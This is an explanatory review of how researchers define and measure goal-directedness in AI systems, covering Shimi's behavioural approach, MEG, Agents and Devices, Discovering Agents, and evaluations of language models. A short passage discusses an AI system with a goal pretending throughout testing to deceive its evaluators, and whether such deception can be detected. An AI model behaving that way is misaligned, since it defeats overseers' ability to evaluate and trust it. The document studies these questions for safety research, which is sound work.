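Shimi first defended his focus on behavior in 2020. He wanted to know whether capable AI must have goals and whether AI without them would be safer. He argued that competence and safety depend only on what a system does. If two systems behaved identically but differed in goal-directedness, goal-directedness would be a poor guide to competence and safety, so it too should depend only on behavior. He acknowledged that this argument assumes different degrees of goal-directedness always come with different degrees of safety or competence.

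Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that he thought goal-directedness, like anger, is most naturally understood as an internal state. Anger helps us predict who is safe to be around, he argued, but two equally angry people can differ in how safe they are because one is tired and goes to bed, and people can also pretend to be angry. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed but kept the conclusion. He wrote that if someone pretending to be angry would act exactly like an angry person in every possible situation, the difference is irrelevant to whether that person will punch him.

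Ngo found this too remote from anything we could encounter. He thought that two generally intelligent systems that behave identically everywhere would almost certainly think in much the same way, unless one of them were an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket builder that the builder's concept of length is no good because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light. He argued that in practice, knowing a system's internals helps us predict behavior we haven't observed. For example, the full AlphaGo searches through many possible games, while its value network judges a position without search. It would be hard to tell them apart by watching them play, but knowing which one we have helps predict its moves in new positions. Shimi could accept this, since he had always wanted to use internals to estimate behavior.

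Wentworth objected that a property's usefulness for predicting behavior is no reason to define it by behavior, because the property can be a cause of the behavior. For example, whether a car stops in time depends only on how it moves, but worn brakes help predict whether it will stop, and they are not a kind of movement. He also thought the best reason to study goal-directedness was to understand what humans want, which makes the case for a purely behavioral definition less obvious. Shimi replied that his questions were about AI, but he accepted Wentworth's other criticisms of the argument.

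A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), guided by Evan Hubinger, developed the alternative in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*. It starts from an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to one next state, while a nondeterministic one may allow several. For any nondeterministic automaton, there is a deterministic one that gives the same outputs, though it often needs exponentially more states. So an automaton can be nondeterministic in its behavior, in the sense that a nondeterministic description of what it does is simpler, while its mechanism is deterministic.

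By analogy, a system is *mechanistically* goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The goal should take up a compact part of the machinery, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. The definition leaves out far-sightedness, because a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one may differ by a single parameter. The central conjecture is that systems that behave as if they had goals will also have this structure, at least if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. The conjecture would be false if a large collection of rules of thumb could do as well.

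Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures, given enough competence and generalization. He disagreed about an example in which a maze solver that uses good rules of thumb behaves the same as one that searches systematically. He replied that the two would behave differently if we compared them on all mazes, and that they look alike only because we test them on a few.

He also suggested that when a system has a separate goal and optimizer, a simple model of the optimizer may predict the system's behavior better than the intentional stance does. This is a problem for his own baseline, the score of the best short program, which he subtracts from explainability. If a short program can imitate the optimizer, the difference shrinks, and a goal may seem unnecessary to explain a system built explicitly to pursue one.

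In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi gave a more modest case for starting with behavior. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce certain behavior, so it helps to know which behavior. He denied being a behaviorist, since Dennett does ascribe beliefs and desires to systems, though only from their behavior. He also thought that a system's training data and learning algorithm could help show what it has reason to believe. He accepted that he would be wrong if nobody could formalize the relevant range of behavior, but he had seen no convincing argument that this was impossible.

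A commenter pointed out that a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way it was capable of, for instance to deceive someone. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. He said it might pursue one goal as a means to another, as when it builds a robot to do a job, but he found it hard to imagine a system achieving a goal without pursuing any goal at all.

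The definition can handle deception because it uses complete behavior, which includes what the system does after it stops pretending. The explainability factor might work even if the system pretends for a long time, as long as a policy trained for the same goal would also pretend. But someone who tests a real system sees only part of its behavior, and the system may be pretending during the whole test. The commenter suggested looking for signs of deception in the system's structure, but Shimi wasn't sure that anyone could detect them yet.

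The dispute over behavior and structure was still unresolved four years later. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems with inferring goals from behavior and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Dennett, by contrast, had insisted that whether the intentional stance works on a system is an objective fact.

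## How other formal definitions of agency make the same choices

Anyone measuring goal-directedness has to decide which goals count, what alternative explanation a goal must improve on, and how to treat a system that pursues its goal badly. They also need to know whether rescaling the goal changes the result and how much of the system's behavior they have to observe.

### Agents and devices

Shimi made each goal compete with the best short program. Three years earlier, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had set up a similar contest using probabilities. Their *device* is a rule that gives a system's next action from what it has seen and done so far. Their *agent* is a utility function together with a policy that usually maximizes it. The observer starts out thinking each kind of explanation equally likely, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

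P(agent | actions) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the candidate goals, and D is the same average over all the candidate devices. A flexible class of explanations is penalized because it spreads its probability over many behaviors that didn't happen.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The only candidate goals were the four balloons. A device chose its move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 different rules. The published likelihoods give these odds:

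| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. "Device" won because it predicted the random moves less badly than the other explanation, but a uniform guess, which gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, would have predicted them better than either.

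The result can also depend on which goals the observer allows. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. With a single fixed goal, the device explanation was better, but the agent explanation was much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change goals.

"Agents and Devices" describes a problem that Shimi later had with the length limit on his short programs. If a device can be any program and is penalized only for its length, then some device combines a planner with a goal and imitates the agent with a fixed extra penalty. The evidence for agency can then never exceed that penalty, however long one watches. Penalizing slow programs helps, but if agents' planning time isn't penalized, everything may start to look like an agent. The paper suggests doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, which is one of many possible corrections.

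### Allowing for bad play

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions most of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. They average over all possible error rates, so a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. Only the set of best actions matters, so adding a constant to every action's value, which ruined Shimi's measure of error, changes nothing. The drawback is that all mistakes count the same, so for Shimi's seeker, waiting would be as bad as walking away from the mark.

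Their general framework also lets the agent be uncertain about its environment and learn from experience, so acting sensibly on a false belief need not count as a mistake. The later paper *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, by McGregor, Virgo and colleagues (2024), again makes beliefs explicit, attributing both goals and beliefs to stochastic (partly random) processes. A sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), takes a coinductive approach, a mathematical style suited to systems that run without end.

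In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that does distinguish mistakes that lose little utility from those that lose a lot. They don't cite Shimi, but their question is close to the one behind his explainability factor: how well can we predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a given utility function?

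The calculation has three steps:

1. For every level of expected utility that some policy can attain, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. (*Entropy* measures the randomness and is highest when all actions are equally likely.) This gives a family of model players, from the best possible to the worst, with no assumptions about them beyond how well they do.
2. For each model player, take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the real system's action, and average this over what the system does. The average is the negative of the *cross-entropy*, a standard measure of prediction error. It is 0 for perfect prediction and falls as predictions get worse.
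3. Choose the model player that predicts best, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

In symbols, with μ for a model player and k for the number of actions available:

MEG = max over μ of the average of [ln μ(action | situation) − ln(1/k)]

If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms in brackets before averaging.

Take a mouse that can see whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right and then goes one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each model player goes toward the cheese with some fixed probability, and there is one for every probability from 0 to 1. If the real mouse goes toward the cheese with probability p, the model player with the same p predicts it best. The score is then

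p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

A mouse that always takes the better action gets the maximum score, ln 2, or about 0.69. The score falls quickly as the mouse makes more mistakes. If it takes the better action 75 percent of the time, it scores −0.216 − 0.347 + 0.693, or about 0.13, which is less than a fifth of the maximum. At 50 percent it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for 80 percent, which agrees with the formula.

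A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since it is just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest negating the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave this step out for simplicity.

They prove that MEG stays the same if one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any number except 0. These changes relabel the levels of utility but leave the family of model players the same. The more obvious method, plugging the utilities straight into the usual formula for a noisy chooser, lacks this property. For the mouse above, that formula predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.88, or 0.98 if the utilities are doubled, so a mouse that never misses would seem more strongly directed at twice the utility.

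MEG is always 0 if the system can't affect the utility. Its upper limit grows with the number of decisions, so a system that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 6.9. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as an amount of evidence. It isn't a percentage that one can compare across tasks of different sizes.

They tested it in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the walker toward it. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they widened the goal to three squares, the best policy scored only 16.8, because more policies succeed by accident when the goal is easy. (With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9.)

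Policies that made random moves scored much lower. For the environment's own reward, a policy that moved randomly 10 percent of the time scored 2.4, and one that did so 50 percent of the time scored 0.2. This is probably because good model players rarely make serious mistakes, while a random step beside a cliff can be a very serious one. When the researchers instead had a neural network search for the utility function that best explained the 10 percent policy, the score was 26.1. A policy that plays badly can therefore still score well on MEG, but mainly if its serious mistakes are rarer than its minor ones.

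### Which goals count

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with a uniform guess, a much weaker baseline than Shimi's short program. A mouse that always goes right, like the always-right program in the corridors, scores 0 for the cheese because it goes toward the cheese only half the time. But it scores the full 0.69 for a utility function that rewards being on the right. Shimi's fifth number was meant to catch such cases. MEG has no equivalent, so its users must decide in advance whether being on the right is a goal worth considering.

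MacDermott and colleagues exclude Shah's trivial utility functions in much the way Shimi did. They define utility over chosen variables, such as the states of the environment, and leave out the system's own actions. Including the actions and allowing enough utility functions would give every deterministic policy the highest possible score. For this reason, they think measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it outputs would be uninformative. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, which would be closer to Shimi's rule that a goal must be simpler than the program.

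Leaving out a variable can also cause errors, because a system strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps when the goal lies far in the future. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer variables, and those variables capture everything about its decisions that bears on the outcome, its MEG for the nearer variables is at least as high as for the outcome. One can therefore look for a goal about next week by measuring MEG for tomorrow's variables. But a high score for those variables doesn't show that the system has any goal beyond tomorrow.

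### What the system would do if things were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This comes closer to complete behavior than a single path through a grid or an average over a policy's usual situations. The paper cites the literature review Shimi co-wrote, but only as a broader survey, and its definition doesn't use his four numbers.

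"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 percent. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water doesn't, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

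Similar experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. But it would still adapt to changes in where the cheese is even if getting the cheese had no further effects, because it wants the cheese itself.

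This is close to Shah's test of changing the rules of TicTacToe, and it is stricter than Shimi's factors. His seeker scores perfectly on those factors, but if someone swaps its controls so that "left" moves it right, it walks away from the mark and keeps pushing against the wall. A thermostat fails in the same way if its heater starts cooling the room. Kenton and colleagues note that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer learns.

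They criticize *Agents and Devices* for looking only at what a system actually does, which might make the rock look like an agent. This seems too harsh, since a rock that does nothing also has a very short description as a device. Their stronger criticism is that when a system makes only one two-way choice, the description of its behavior is already so short that a goal can't shorten it.

Their own method has trouble with incompetent agents. They prove that it correctly identifies who is deciding and what each decider values, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change. The method also gives only a yes or no answer, not a degree. MacDermott, who worked on both papers, later pointed out with his colleagues that its answer depends on which variables the modeler labels as "mechanisms", the adjustable rules by which one thing affects another, so the same mouse comes out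 as an agent in one diagram and not in another.

MEG needs no such labels, but it covers only the situations a policy encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then encounter different situations and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG under deliberate changes to the environment, like those Kenton and colleagues use, but leave this for future work. MEG would then depend on behavior across a set of environments, which is close to Shimi's starting point.

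### Whether such a measure can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that such a measure shows only how well a system fits the model chosen for it. They don't cite Shimi, and their main target is MEG.

Some of their objections are technical. If the mouse is in a grid without cheese, or with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes, no strategy is better than any other. They argue that wandering about then looks the same as pursuing the goal. But MEG gives 0 in both cases, because every policy gets the same utility, so the only model player to compare the mouse with is one that chooses uniformly at random. They answer that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviors tie. They do tie, but that doesn't make the mouse goal-directed.

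Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse's behavior in one grid doesn't show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, or whether it would still want cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Shimi's use of many environments could rule out some of these possibilities, but someone can always propose a finer distinction that the chosen environments don't test. Collman's banana example raised the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard add that real systems act among other agents. When each of two mice must predict what the other will do, the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

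Orseau and colleagues concede that their probability is subjective. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on the chosen variables, and MacDermott and colleagues say the same of their evidence. This doesn't make the results a matter of taste, because two people who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the situations will compute the same MEG for the same policy. Dennett's claim that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact can still hold if it is made conditional on those choices.

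Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether one can avoid the problem by looking inside the network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because the classifier used only raw weights. Other researchers examine a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs.

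### Language models and trained agents

A system that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying, and most of these measures don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so. Shah is one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

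(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimeters high on average, a model's abilities would allow 17, and the model builds one of 16.5. The model scores 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow. Adding a constant to all the results or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the score, because the changes cancel out.

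They cite the literature review as an example of work that equates goal-directedness with task performance. That description fits Shimi's generalization factor better than it fits the review.

The tasks involved three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but the measurements had a typical error of about 10 percent. In another, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. A third task added the building itself. There was a 20 percent chance that a random action would replace the model's own, and a 20 percent chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia would appear. The last task combined all of these. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested the parts separately, such as by asking only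 for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most scored below 1, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

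The method depends on splitting a task into parts that each require less motivation than the whole. It also measures only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may be pursuing brevity when it stops taking measurements. Its low score would then reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals. Shimi's long list of goals, each with its own numbers, could allow for this possibility.

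*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes of a model's activations, partly because failure may reflect a lack of ability. Task difficulty and irrelevant cues that looked like goals both affected the model's behavior. The behavior was robust when the researchers transformed the task without making it harder, and when reaching the goal required reaching an intermediate goal first.

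Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied much simpler systems but could vary their training systematically. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. The training had either one stage or two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 objects form 276 possible pairs, and the agents had never trained on most of the objects.

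For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determines the probability of choosing one object over the other. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the predictions, but doubling them makes the predicted choices more decisive, so the scale matters here. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the direction of preference in the rest 89.73 percent of the time.

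These 24 numbers can be used to answer a particular question about 276 situations, which is close to what Shimi hoped for. They aren't sufficient in the strict sense because the predictions are sometimes wrong, although some of the errors may be near ties that 100 trials per pair are too few to resolve.

Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training alone, with a model of how an agent comes to value each color and shape. They enlarged their set of agents to 298 and fitted the same 57 parameters for all of them. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and shape usually mattered more than color. The preference for shape probably comes from the type of network they used. They also trained only one agent for each sequence of objects.
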